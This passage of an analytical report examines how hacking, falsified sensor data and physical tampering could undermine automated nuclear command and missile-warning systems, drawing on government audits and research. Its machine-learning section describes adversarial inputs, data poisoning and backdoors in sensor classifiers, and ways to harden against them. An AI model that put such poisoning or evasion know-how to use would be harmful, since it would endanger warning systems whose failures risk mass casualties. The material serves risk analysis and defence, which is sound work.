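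A spy can also cause a crisis by accident. Reconnaissance software enters a network in much the same way as sabotage software, and Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. Lindsay describes a state that probes a rival's NC3 only to confirm that the rival has a working deterrent, which would normally make both sides safer. If the rival finds the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the software can also do damage, and it may assume that it can. Identifying the intruder usually takes weeks, according to Dunnmon (2017) in *Nuclear Command and Control in the Twenty-First Century*, and a crisis may not last that long.

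Blocking a message generally takes less knowledge than forging one, since the intruder only has to break a link. If a launch crew hears nothing, its officers can try another radio or contact a neighbouring crew. An automated step has only the responses that its designers gave it, and some designs treat silence as information. Perimeter checked whether it could still reach the General Staff, so an intruder who cut that link would have met one of its conditions for passing on launch authority. (The system would still have needed to detect a nuclear explosion.)

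The usual defence against blocking is redundancy, which means having spare sensors, communication links and weapons. Copies of the same equipment are not enough, because a single flaw could disable all of them. Lindsay therefore also favours using different kinds of systems. But he notes that these are much harder for engineers to integrate, and that redundancy costs money and gives operators more to process.

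In October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour, longer than a Russian missile takes to reach the United States. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly fitted circuit card and found no sign of an intruder, but the outage raised the question of whether somebody could block the link on purpose. The crew would have no quick way to tell such an attack from a fault.

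False information is harder to notice than a dead communications link, because the equipment seems to be working. A warning officer who receives an odd report can compare it with other sensors and consider whether an attack makes political sense. Software that passes the report straight to the next step applies only the checks its designers included, so an intruder has to satisfy those checks but doesn't have to convince a person.

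Independent sources of data and tested code are both defences, but testing has limits. Dunnmon uses a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code. By that measure, the Linux operating system, which had about 15 million lines in 2011, would have contained some 15,000 errors. Most would not have helped an intruder, but nobody could have been sure of finding all those that would. Engineers can sometimes prove that a piece of code lacks a particular kind of flaw, most easily in small programs. They cannot examine behaviour learned from data in the same way, and an intruder might also have altered the data during training.

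A forged launch order is the most frightening possibility and probably the hardest to carry out. An intruder who controlled the radio link could delay or destroy an order but could not write a valid one without the codes that American crews check it against. Under the two-person rule, the intruder would also have to deceive or recruit two people instead of one. If a machine received, checked and carried out orders by itself, an intruder would need only the codes to launch.

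These protections have had gaps. Dunnmon, drawing on Blair's work, lists documented weaknesses, though no attacks, in the American land-based missile force. One was a backup antenna through which someone might have passed false orders. Authentication also doesn't stop an intruder from blocking orders, and can even make blocking easier, because a crew must reject a genuine order if an intruder has damaged enough of it. Codes therefore do much more to prevent unauthorized use (the "never" half of the always/never requirement) than to ensure that genuine orders are carried out (the "always" half).

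### What the audits found

The Defense Science Board's study is one of the most direct public assessments of how American nuclear forces would fare against hackers. Its 24-member task force worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two mainly use known flaws, those in the middle two can find new ones, and those in the top two can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had top-tier abilities.

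The board found that the United States regularly evaluated its nuclear deterrent for reliability and readiness but had not assessed most of the systems end to end against a top-tier attack. A 2007 Air Force study had only partly assessed the land-based missiles. The board reported a lack of testing, which does not show that the systems would have failed.

The board was also worried because, in exercises, small teams of friendly hackers using tools that anyone could download had disrupted ordinary American forces so badly that organisers typically had to start again without the hacking. It wanted Strategic Command to make sure that NC3 and the nuclear delivery systems would keep working under a top-tier cyberattack. It also wanted to isolate a small part of the conventional force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of hundreds, and bar those aircraft from also serving as nuclear bombers. A president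 would then have a dependable non-nuclear response to a catastrophic cyberattack.

Even with these measures, the board did not believe the United States could fully defend its systems against top-tier attackers. It relied partly on deterrence, because the few states with such abilities had much to lose and the United States was confident it could identify the source of a very large attack. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since it uses the threat of retaliation to protect the systems needed for retaliation. It is also least convincing for an intrusion that nobody notices until the weapons fail.

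In 2018 a study group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, considered scenarios including false warnings and broken communications. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, concluded that technical measures alone could not eliminate the threat.

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed tests that the Department of Defense ran on weapon systems in development between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all of them, testers found flaws serious enough to endanger the mission. A two-person team gained access to one system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A defence official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined adversary could spend months or years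 on an attack. In one case, the developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used uncorrected flaws to take control of the system.

The findings about detection matter more for automated nuclear systems, because they show how little a human supervisor may notice. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. One team could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system while the operators were using it.

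GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were nuclear. The developers may also have repaired the flaws before the weapons entered service, and states protect their core nuclear systems more heavily than most other systems. Some of the tested systems did better than others, and one kept out remote attackers but not people with an account or physical access. But the tests probably understated the danger in some respects. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts.

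GAO has also audited the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that designs, builds and maintains American warheads through contractors. It does not command the weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the agency followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring threats continuously. The results differed across NNSA's three kinds of computing.

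| Kind of computing | What it includes | What NNSA had done by September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers for weapon design and other work | Four practices fully and two partly |
| Operational technology | Manufacturing equipment and building controls | No practice fully |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Computing inside weapons or in contact with them | Most practices, but no risk strategy specific to weapons |

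Oversight was weakest for subcontractors. Three of the seven contractors that run NNSA sites did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. GAO concluded that NNSA had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations but acted on them slowly. GAO reported that the agency had not fully implemented any by May 2023. NNSA completed a strategy for the computing in its weapons in September 2023 and a plan for the resources its manufacturing systems needed in February 2024. Several other recommendations depended on a revised security directive, and NNSA postponed its target date for the directive from April 2023 to December 2024.

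In July 2025, intruders entered NNSA systems by exploiting flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft document-sharing program that many other organisations also used. The Department of Energy said that the breach affected a very small number of systems, and nobody has shown publicly that the intruders obtained classified information. The breach shows that an outsider could enter part of the agency's network, but not that the same route led to a warhead or to NC3.

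### Old equipment and new equipment

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, according to NNSA officials, current American nuclear weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they rely on older technology. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. NNSA's factories already contain more. The agency estimated that its sites could have hundreds of thousands of industrial systems with embedded computing, and it had not yet finished listing them.

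Age also weakens a system, because equipment wears out and old software stops receiving security fixes. Dunnmon notes that British missile submarines used an architecture based on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting for ordinary users in 2014. That year the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Cecil Haney, told the Senate that the ageing NC3 system still met its purpose but that the risk to its mission was increasing. Old equipment may also be unable to detect an intruder. The Defense Science Board recommended cutting legacy systems off from the wider military network wherever the department could not maintain them promptly.

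The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (Dumbacher, 2021) reports a Nuclear Threat Initiative review of more than 40 modernisation programmes. Almost 90 per cent of the systems will gain new digital components, and nearly a quarter will gain new automation or machine learning. The plans include faster links for warning satellites, automated help with retargeting bombers in flight, and machine learning to process some early warning data. The review found no plan for a "dead hand". The percentages count programmes with any such addition, so they do not measure how much of a system will be digital or how important its automation will be.

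Each new component brings code, suppliers and often connections that an intruder could attack. Security work also lagged behind development. By Dumbacher's count, 21 programmes had reached the later stages of research and development, when protection is harder to add. Commercial products may also add risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, mentions proposals to use commercial systems in future NC3. A rival can obtain a commercial product and study it at leisure, and a flaw in it may expose every customer at once, as happened with SharePoint.

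The old systems cannot realistically be kept forever, because many have reached or passed the end of their expected lives. Dumbacher argues that current digital technology is the most efficient way to replace them. New technology can also improve security through stronger codes for authenticating orders, better records of who did what on a network, and automatic correction of corrupted data. But a weapon can have digital parts without a permanent network connection. Federal News Network reported that a later Defense Science Board task force advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default". Following that advice would preserve some of the protection that old equipment had by accident.

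### Why control is hard and secrecy is dangerous

Lindsay argues that outsiders tend to overestimate how easily a hacker could take over a nuclear force, and that they tend to overlook what could go wrong if the hacker even partly succeeded.

To take covert control of part of an enemy's NC3, an attacker would need lengthy reconnaissance and expert knowledge of that country's equipment. It would also have to test and rehearse the operation, and predict how the target organisation's staff would respond when their systems malfunctioned. Hackers have to tailor almost every intrusion to its target, unlike engineers, who can test a weapon design and then build many copies. They also need reports back from inside the network, which air gaps make difficult. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it targeted an enrichment plant, which Lindsay expects to be easier to attack than the command system of a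 working arsenal.

He therefore expects few non-state groups to manage it. The most likely attackers are other nuclear powers, because a state that takes such a risk will want military forces to fall back on if the victim discovers the intrusion. He also doubts the common view that attack in cyberspace is always easier than defence, at least for complex and valuable targets that their owners monitor closely.

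He also argues that a state must reveal its nuclear weapons if it wants them to deter anyone, but must hide an intrusion into a rival's systems because the rival could repair the damage if it found out. One state might therefore secretly disable part of a rival's nuclear force while the rival still believes that its deterrent works.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could lead to war. Two states dispute something worth 100 points to each. Both think each side has an even chance of winning a war, and that the attacker would lose 500 points to nuclear retaliation. The attacker then values war at 50 minus 500, or −450, and would accept almost any settlement to avoid it. Now suppose the attacker secretly disables the rival's command system. It believes it would win nine times out of ten and lose only 10 points in the fighting, so it values war at 90 minus 10, or 80, and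 will not settle for less. The rival still thinks war is worth −450 to the attacker, so it treats the new demand as a bluff and concedes nothing. The attacker cannot correct this mistake without giving up its advantage.

Lindsay considers this example the most dangerous of 21 ways in which he thinks cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation, because neither side in it has panicked or misread a screen. Most of the others require someone to make a mistake, and many need several further assumptions. He calls all of them very unlikely, though he thinks they slightly raise the overall risk of nuclear war.

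If covert control is so difficult, a sensible attacker should rarely trust that it has disabled an arsenal, and against the United States or Russia it would have to worry about every submarine at sea. But an attacker could still strike because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. Lindsay lists overconfidence as a separate danger, in which the intrusion works less well than the attacker thinks and the victim can still retaliate. An intrusion may also stop working once war begins, as fighting damages networks and the enemy switches to reserve methods. An attacker who expects this has a reason to strike early.

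The danger is greatest when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a stronger nuclear power with skilled hackers. Lindsay gives North Korea and the United States as the clearest case. Earlier evidence on why states automate also suggests that a government that suspects a hidden intrusion may lose confidence in its second-strike capability. It may then look for a more automatic way to guarantee retaliation, which would add software to a system whose software it already distrusts.

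### What AI-assisted hacking changes

No computer system is perfectly secure. Avin and Amadae explain that defences work by making an attack require too many resources or too much risk to attempt. In 2019 they argued that automation and machine learning could reduce the resources needed at several stages, from sorting purchasing records for clues about a rival's equipment to searching code for flaws and disguising traffic inside a network. States could already do all of this with enough skilled people, but if attacks required fewer resources, systems that are secure in practice could become vulnerable.

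Developers and governments now assess the cyber abilities of AI models directly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades its models on its own scale, whose highest level is "Critical". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models.

Neither has published a test against a nuclear system. OpenAI graded its own products. A model's skill against ordinary computers also does not show how it would perform against an air-gapped network of unfamiliar military equipment.

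AI probably helps an intruder most against the contractors and office networks around a nuclear force, which run common software and hold useful information. It should help much less with forging an order, since skill at finding flaws does not reveal a code locked in a safe. AI also does not remove the need for physical access to an isolated machine or for a reliable guess about how a foreign crew will behave. So the risk of spying should grow first, followed by the risk of blocked messages and false information wherever the systems that carry them connect to wider networks.

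AI also weakens the Defense Science Board's case for relying on deterrence, which assumed that only a few states, all with much to lose, had top-tier abilities. If AI lets a less capable group find new flaws as quickly as a major intelligence agency, more attackers will have some of the top tiers' abilities, and some of them will be harder to deter. These new attackers would still lack the spies, suppliers and years of preparation that a full attack on NC3 seems to require.

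Defenders can use the same tools, and they can search source code that an attacker may never see. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting considered searching for software flaws one of the safer uses of AI around nuclear weapons. They also wanted special testing for any AI in nuclear-related systems, including tests of whether an adversary could manipulate it. Finding a flaw faster is useful only if somebody repairs it, and the developers who corrected one flaw out of 20 already knew about the other 19.

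## Can the data behind an automated warning be falsified?

An opponent may be able to corrupt a warning without breaking into any computer, because warning software relies on what its sensors detect. Researchers have repeatedly fooled infrared and radar recognition software in laboratories and simulations. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against a real missile-warning system, where it would probably be much harder. But the weakness is common in machine learning, and the United States is now paying companies to add machine learning to missile warning.

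### How software would recognise a missile

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. In missile warning, it would sort tracks, each a series of sightings of one moving hot spot, by features such as speed, shape and altitude. To train the classifier, engineers collect old tracks whose causes they know, label each one "missile" or "not a missile", and adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

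The trained classifier gives each new track a score, for example from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the missiles in the training data. People choose the score at or above which the software reports a track as a missile, such as 0.7. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer missiles but reports more false tracks. A test launch can score as highly as a nuclear strike, so a high score does not mean that an attack is likely.

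Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, has developed a classifier of this kind for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that watch for rocket plumes. According to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and see some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A false alarm here is a track that turns out not to be a missile, not an alert to the president. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, machine learning cut false alarms by 80 per cent without discarding any real event.

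Sodders does not give the number of real events in the trial. If real events made up the same share of the trial as of daily work, there were only about 80, and a classifier that misses one missile in a hundred would have about a 45 per cent chance of catching all 80. The trial may well have included more real events.

The accounts also differ on what happens to a track the software rejects. Sodders describes a system that shows operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Software that hides rejected tracks can lose a real missile without anyone noticing. Marking them instead lets the operator correct the error, but saves the operator less work.

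Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use of Northrop's classifier would start in 2025. There is no clear public confirmation that it did. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software in September 2025, but this does not establish that the software includes the classifier.

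The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising a machine, or straight into an automated process.

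DIU's project description does not mention nuclear warning, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. But the same satellites and radars often serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so the software could end up close to nuclear warning. According to Saltini and colleagues, Strategic Command's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising how NC3 collects and processes data, though humans would keep the final say on nuclear use.

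Automated warning software can fail even if its computers are secure. An attacker may alter what the sensors detect or corrupt the model's training data, or a situation may arise that resembles nothing in that data.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly so that a model gives a different answer. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x, δ is the change and ε is a limit on its size, then x + δ is adversarial when

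‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

while the object itself remains what it was. The limit matters, because any model will fail if the change is large enough. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on radar classifiers, therefore defines robustness as accuracy against a standard attack with a stated limit.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a simplified model adds up 10,000 pixel values with equal weights. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of it cancels out, and the total typically shifts by about 100 times the change in one pixel. An attacker who knows the model can change every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction, which shifts the total by 10,000 times that change. Real networks are much more complicated, but they too can be far more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones.

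Zhao, Xiong and colleagues measured this in infrared images in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026). One of their tests used YOLO-v8, a common object detector, on 4,200 street scenes with people, cars, buses, motorcycles, trucks and lights. Three of the attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 per cent. The scores below combine how well the detector found and labelled objects, and a perfect score is 100.

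| Images | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Three attacks with the 3 per cent limit | 11.8 to 12.7 | 67.1 to 70.6 |
| Random noise | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Blur | 57.3 | 52.4 |

The ordinary detector still worked on images with noise and blur but almost stopped working under attack. Three other detectors that Zhao and colleagues tested on the same images also scored below 20 in these attacks.

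The hardened detector had learned from attacked images with correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues also used a physical pattern to guide the training. A car and a person each look brighter or darker in infrared as the weather changes, but which of the two is warmer usually stays the same, so the training favoured answers consistent with this order. A similar approach might help missile warning, because a rocket's heat and acceleration also obey physical laws.

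Here, hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly eight points. The losses can be larger elsewhere. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of hardened image classifiers, those tested on a large set of photographs correctly identified 50 to 84 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 93.58 per cent for an ordinary reference model, though some of this gap comes from differences in the models' designs. *ARMOR* adds that hardened models often need larger networks, which take longer to run. In a warning system, lower accuracy on unaltered data would mean more missed launches or more false tracks every day, in exchange for protection against a deception that may never happen.

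### How far the experiments apply to missile warning

Zhao and colleagues changed the pixels directly, which an outsider could do to a warning satellite only by getting into its data. Their results therefore measure how sensitive a detector is, not what an outsider could achieve. In earlier experiments they cite, heat-emitting bulbs and infrared patches deceived detectors of pedestrians and vehicles, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

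Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied a comparable problem in synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving platform into a detailed image of the ground. Their simulated attacker could alter the scene on and around a vehicle but could not tamper with the radar's data and did not know its viewing angle. The attack still fooled one classifier 69.1 per cent of the time. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, and Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this type of radar. They also point out that people find these radar images hard to read. An analyst who might spot something odd in a photograph would therefore depend on software to interpret the radar image.

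Secrecy gives real warning systems some protection. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) notes that effective attacks on radar classifiers require detailed knowledge of the radar's geometry and settings, the target and its surroundings. But it also describes how an attacker can partly get around this by simulating radar data of its own equipment, training a substitute model on the data and preparing an attack against the substitute. This is a concern for missile warning because the country that builds a missile knows better than anyone what it looks like to a sensor. The country would still have to guess how closely its substitute resembled the real system.

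Missile warning also differs from these experiments in ways that favour the defender. A rocket plume is extremely hot and hard to disguise, and a classifier like Northrop's examines a track over time, so a false event would have to move like a missile as well as look like one. Attacks would therefore probably succeed less often than in the laboratory, but no public experiment has measured how often.

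Deliberate falsification is more obviously a threat to the detection of real missiles than a source of false alarms. A country planning a surprise attack would want its missiles to look like false tracks. It would hardly ever want the other side to think it had launched when it had not, since that could provoke a nuclear strike. A third country, or a group that hoped to start a war between two others, might want to create a false alarm, but few of them could convincingly imitate a missile attack. A filter that hides rejected tracks would make it easier to disguise a real attack, because the attacker would have to fool only the software.

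### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns to make mistakes. An attacker does not need access to the finished warning system, because the examples may come from contractors, purchased data or simulations. A rival could even influence genuine recordings by conducting misleading test flights in view of the satellites.

The hardest kind of data poisoning to notice is a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular mark. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with cruder poisoning, which gave some examples the wrong labels, on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Wrong labels visibly damaged the models' ordinary performance. The backdoors worked in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending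 on the model and the amount of poison, and reduced accuracy on clean pictures by at most 3.3 percentage points. That largest loss occurred when 20 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and an outsider would struggle to poison that much of a military data set.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports a more relevant result, from a public American collection of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers left the vehicles unchanged but gave the background a speckle pattern that depended on the type of vehicle. A model trained on these images learned to rely heavily on the background. It identified 99.86 per cent of vehicles in test images with the same patterns, but only 82.18 per cent in the original images.

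The 99.86 per cent is more worrying because developers often set aside part of their data for testing, and if the whole collection is poisoned, the model will look almost perfect in the test. Testing on an independent set of clean images would have exposed this problem, but it would not expose a backdoor, because a backdoored model also performs well on clean data. The defence has to start earlier, with records of where each example came from and checks on the people and companies that supplied it. DIU wants a record of where the data came from, and documents that let the government evaluate the training data. It also wants the software to retrain while in service, so these checks would have to continue for as long as the system operates.

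In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) recommended rigorous tests against data poisoning before any use of AI in nuclear weapon systems, and continuous checks afterwards. They warned that methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage and that poisoning often goes undetected until the system makes a mistake. In an early-warning system, that mistake could happen during the first real attack.

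A government that planted a backdoor by poisoning training data would have difficulties too, because it could not easily find out whether the backdoor had survived the latest retraining, and a live test might reveal it. The government would therefore have as much reason to doubt its backdoor as to doubt the hidden intrusions that Lindsay describes.

### Attacks unlike the training data

Even without tampering, an AI system can fail in conditions that neither its rules nor its training cover, which Hruby and Miller call brittle failure. With enough data, machine learning often handles more situations than written rules do, but no data exist on a large nuclear attack.

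Some of the gap is easy to fill because satellites have recorded many launches, so engineers know how common missiles look in infrared. For new or rarely tested missiles, Hruby and Miller expect developers to add simulated data based on the physics of rocket combustion. Stengel told C4ISRNET that Northrop would have to add new foreign weapons to its training scenarios. Until it did, the software might mistake a missile that flew in an unfamiliar way for a false track. Countries also try hard to keep secret how their newest missiles fly.

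Simulating a whole attack is much harder. An attack could involve hundreds of launches within minutes, decoys, and attempts to blind the satellites, perhaps after days of conventional war. Engineers would have to guess the combination. If they tested the model on the same simulator, any wrong assumption would affect both training and testing, and the model could score very well by reproducing their mistake. DIU favours bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. It also favours those who can validate a model against representative operational test cases, but no such cases exist for a nuclear attack.

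Even genuine recordings go out of date as the equipment changes. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so a classifier trained on data from older satellites may encounter types of false track that those satellites never recorded. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, similarly says that systems must cope with new kinds of target, unseen conditions and different sensors, often with few labelled examples. Lemeire and colleagues say labelled radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and many are confidential. Secrecy makes deception harder, but it also leaves researchers with less data for building and checking reliable models.

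*Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) describes one approach, an infrared detector that treats small targets as unexpected patterns against a normal background and uses a statistical test to control the false-alarm rate. According to the paper, it remained robust with limited training data, noise and changes of setting. The approach suits missile warning because satellites constantly record ordinary backgrounds. But a research rocket or an unusual reflection is also unexpected, so the detector could alert an officer to something unusual without identifying it.

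### Where AI could make warnings more reliable

AI could also expose false data. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and search sensor readings for patterns that point to a fault. Technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms, so even a modest improvement in detecting them could be valuable.

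Fault detection is probably the most promising of these uses. Engineers can collect years of readings from healthy sensors and learn from actual breakdowns, so they do not need examples of nuclear war. If the software wrongly suspects a healthy sensor, officers can compare it with another one, as long as the system still shows them the suspect sensor's readings. Comparing signatures has a sound physical basis but works less well for a new missile. Agahi points out that the software may lack the political and military context for judging whether a launch is a threat.

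Removing false tracks could also give officers more time to examine those that remain. Northrop's result is the best public evidence for this, although the trial included no public test against an opponent trying to mislead the software. The benefit also depends on how much officers come to trust the filter.

### Combining different sensors

An older defence against false data is to compare readings from infrared satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles. To fool both, an opponent would have to create two different physical effects that agreed on position, speed and time.

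The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two sensors wrongly indicates a missile in one of every 1,000 ambiguous situations. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in a million situations. If a shared fault makes both wrong once in 10,000 situations, joint errors become about a hundred times more common. Most of the protection from having two sensors therefore comes from their independence.

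Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one picture. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives this way and to help distinguish real warheads from decoys. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future systems, not a measured result.

Fusion can also remove some of the independence between sensors that it relies on. If one model processes both streams, a flaw or backdoor in that model affects its output even when both sensors work perfectly. The model may also learn to rely mainly on one sensor, for example because the infrared data were cleaner in training. An opponent would then need to fool only that sensor. An officer who receives a single score of 0.95 cannot see that the satellite data indicated a launch and the radar data did not, although this disagreement would be the best clue to a false alarm. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lemeire and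 colleagues tested a system that combined infrared with radar, so their results don't show how much fusion would help against a deliberate attack.

A safer design would process each stream with separate software, require each to pass its own threshold, and show officers the separate results beside the combined one. It would catch fewer real attacks if one sensor failed or an enemy destroyed it, so the rules would need an exception for missing data. An opponent might then try to trigger that exception. Fusion also cannot help in the first minutes of Blair's timeline, before the radars have detected anything.

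## What can physical tampering do to a system that acts alone?

People with physical access to a nuclear force's equipment can do things a hacker cannot, such as swapping a component, cutting a cable or carrying off a whole vehicle. Guards, locks and the weapon's design would make it extremely hard to steal an American bomb and set it off. Breaking equipment is much easier, and so is leaving the other side unsure why it broke. Most defences against tampering depend on somebody looking at the equipment and noticing that something is wrong, so they are weaker where a system works unattended.

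### Parts from outside suppliers

A nuclear warhead contains thousands of parts, and missiles and radar networks contain many more. Their makers buy a large share of these parts from other companies, which have suppliers of their own. A counterfeiter may sand the markings off a used chip and sell it as new to make money. A saboteur might alter a chip so that it malfunctions only under rare conditions. Both chips could pass an inspection that checks only whether they work when tested.

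Counterfeit parts are common in ordinary military equipment. A 2012 inquiry by the Senate Armed Services Committee found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the American defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. The same year, GAO ordered 16 military-grade parts from sellers on the internet. None was legitimate, and some sellers supplied parts for part numbers that GAO had made up.

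Audits of the nuclear supply chain mainly show how well the government can keep bad parts out. In late 2013 Congress gave the Department of Energy the power to exclude suppliers that it considered a security risk. GAO reported in 2016 that the department had not used this power or worked out when it should. In 2014 the department's Inspector General found that weapons sites could not always locate the as-built drawings of weapons and components, which an inspector would need to recognise an alteration. In 2022 GAO also found weak oversight of subcontractors' cybersecurity. There is no public case of a saboteur planting an altered part in an American nuclear weapon, but these audits give limited confidence that anyone would have noticed one.

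Even without tampering, an ordinary part can delay a weapons programme and raise its cost. In 2019 NNSA concluded that commercial capacitors costing about $5 each might not last for the planned life of two refurbished weapons, the B61-12 bomb and the W88 warhead. The replacements cost about $75 each, but the change delayed both programmes by more than a year, and NNSA expected it to add over $700 million to their cost. Engineers found the problem by stressing the parts far beyond normal use. Such testing is better at finding weak parts than parts that someone has altered to pass the tests.

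A bad part inside a warhead would most likely produce a dud, since a nuclear explosion needs many parts to work in the right order. That threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A bad part in a warning sensor or relay station can also threaten the "never" half by producing a false signal.

### Guards, fences and checklists

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles were due for retirement and should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried live nuclear ones. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale, where it stood for another nine hours before a ground crew noticed the live warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the warheads knew they were missing.

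Air Force investigators found that several groups of airmen had skipped or rushed their checks. The bomber's navigator looked only at the wing that carried the dummies. Each check should have caught the mistake, but they failed together because each group assumed that another had done its job. A few months later the Pentagon disclosed that the military had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent Taiwan four fuse assemblies for Minuteman missiles instead of helicopter batteries.

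Automation would probably have helped at Minot. An electronic tag on each warhead, with software that raised an alarm when a tag left the storage area, could have exposed the error within minutes. But staff would come to rely on the software, which would track the tags rather than the warheads. An insider who moved a tag from a warhead to a dummy could have taken the warhead out without triggering the alarm, and staff who had stopped looking inside the missiles might not have noticed either.

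Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes weapon parts and stores highly enriched uranium. They cut through several fences, painted slogans on the uranium store's outer wall and struck it with hammers. Electronic sensors detected them, but according to the Department of Energy's Inspector General, guards had grown used to frequent false alarms, and an important camera had been broken for months. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work.

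The break-in shows that people can ignore a detection system once they stop trusting it. It does not show that the activists could have stolen uranium, because they did not get inside the building, which has thick concrete walls. In one of its cyber tests, the Department of Defense also found that operators ignored an intrusion alarm that was always red. Connecting such sensors to an automatic response would remove the problem of complacent guards, but every false alarm would also trigger the response.

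Fences give less protection against an attacker who can fly over them. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia and struck bombers at several air bases, including some that could carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, roughly half of what Ukraine claimed. The drones endangered the bombers but not any warheads, which Russia normally stores separately.

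### Locks, pairs and seals

If an intruder reaches a weapon, other safeguards limit what they can do with it. Governments keep the details secret, but the safeguards' general purposes are public.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock on the weapon | Use by somebody who holds the weapon but not the code | Damage, theft of nuclear material, or use by somebody who has the code |
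| Sensors that wait for the conditions of a real flight | A nuclear explosion in storage or handling | An explosion after a mistaken launch |
| Two-person rule | One dishonest or careless person | Two people who conspire, or who both skip a check |
| Tamper seal | Secret opening of a container or panel | The opening itself, or a good copy of the seal |
| Screening of staff | People whose record or health suggests a risk | Somebody who changes after passing |

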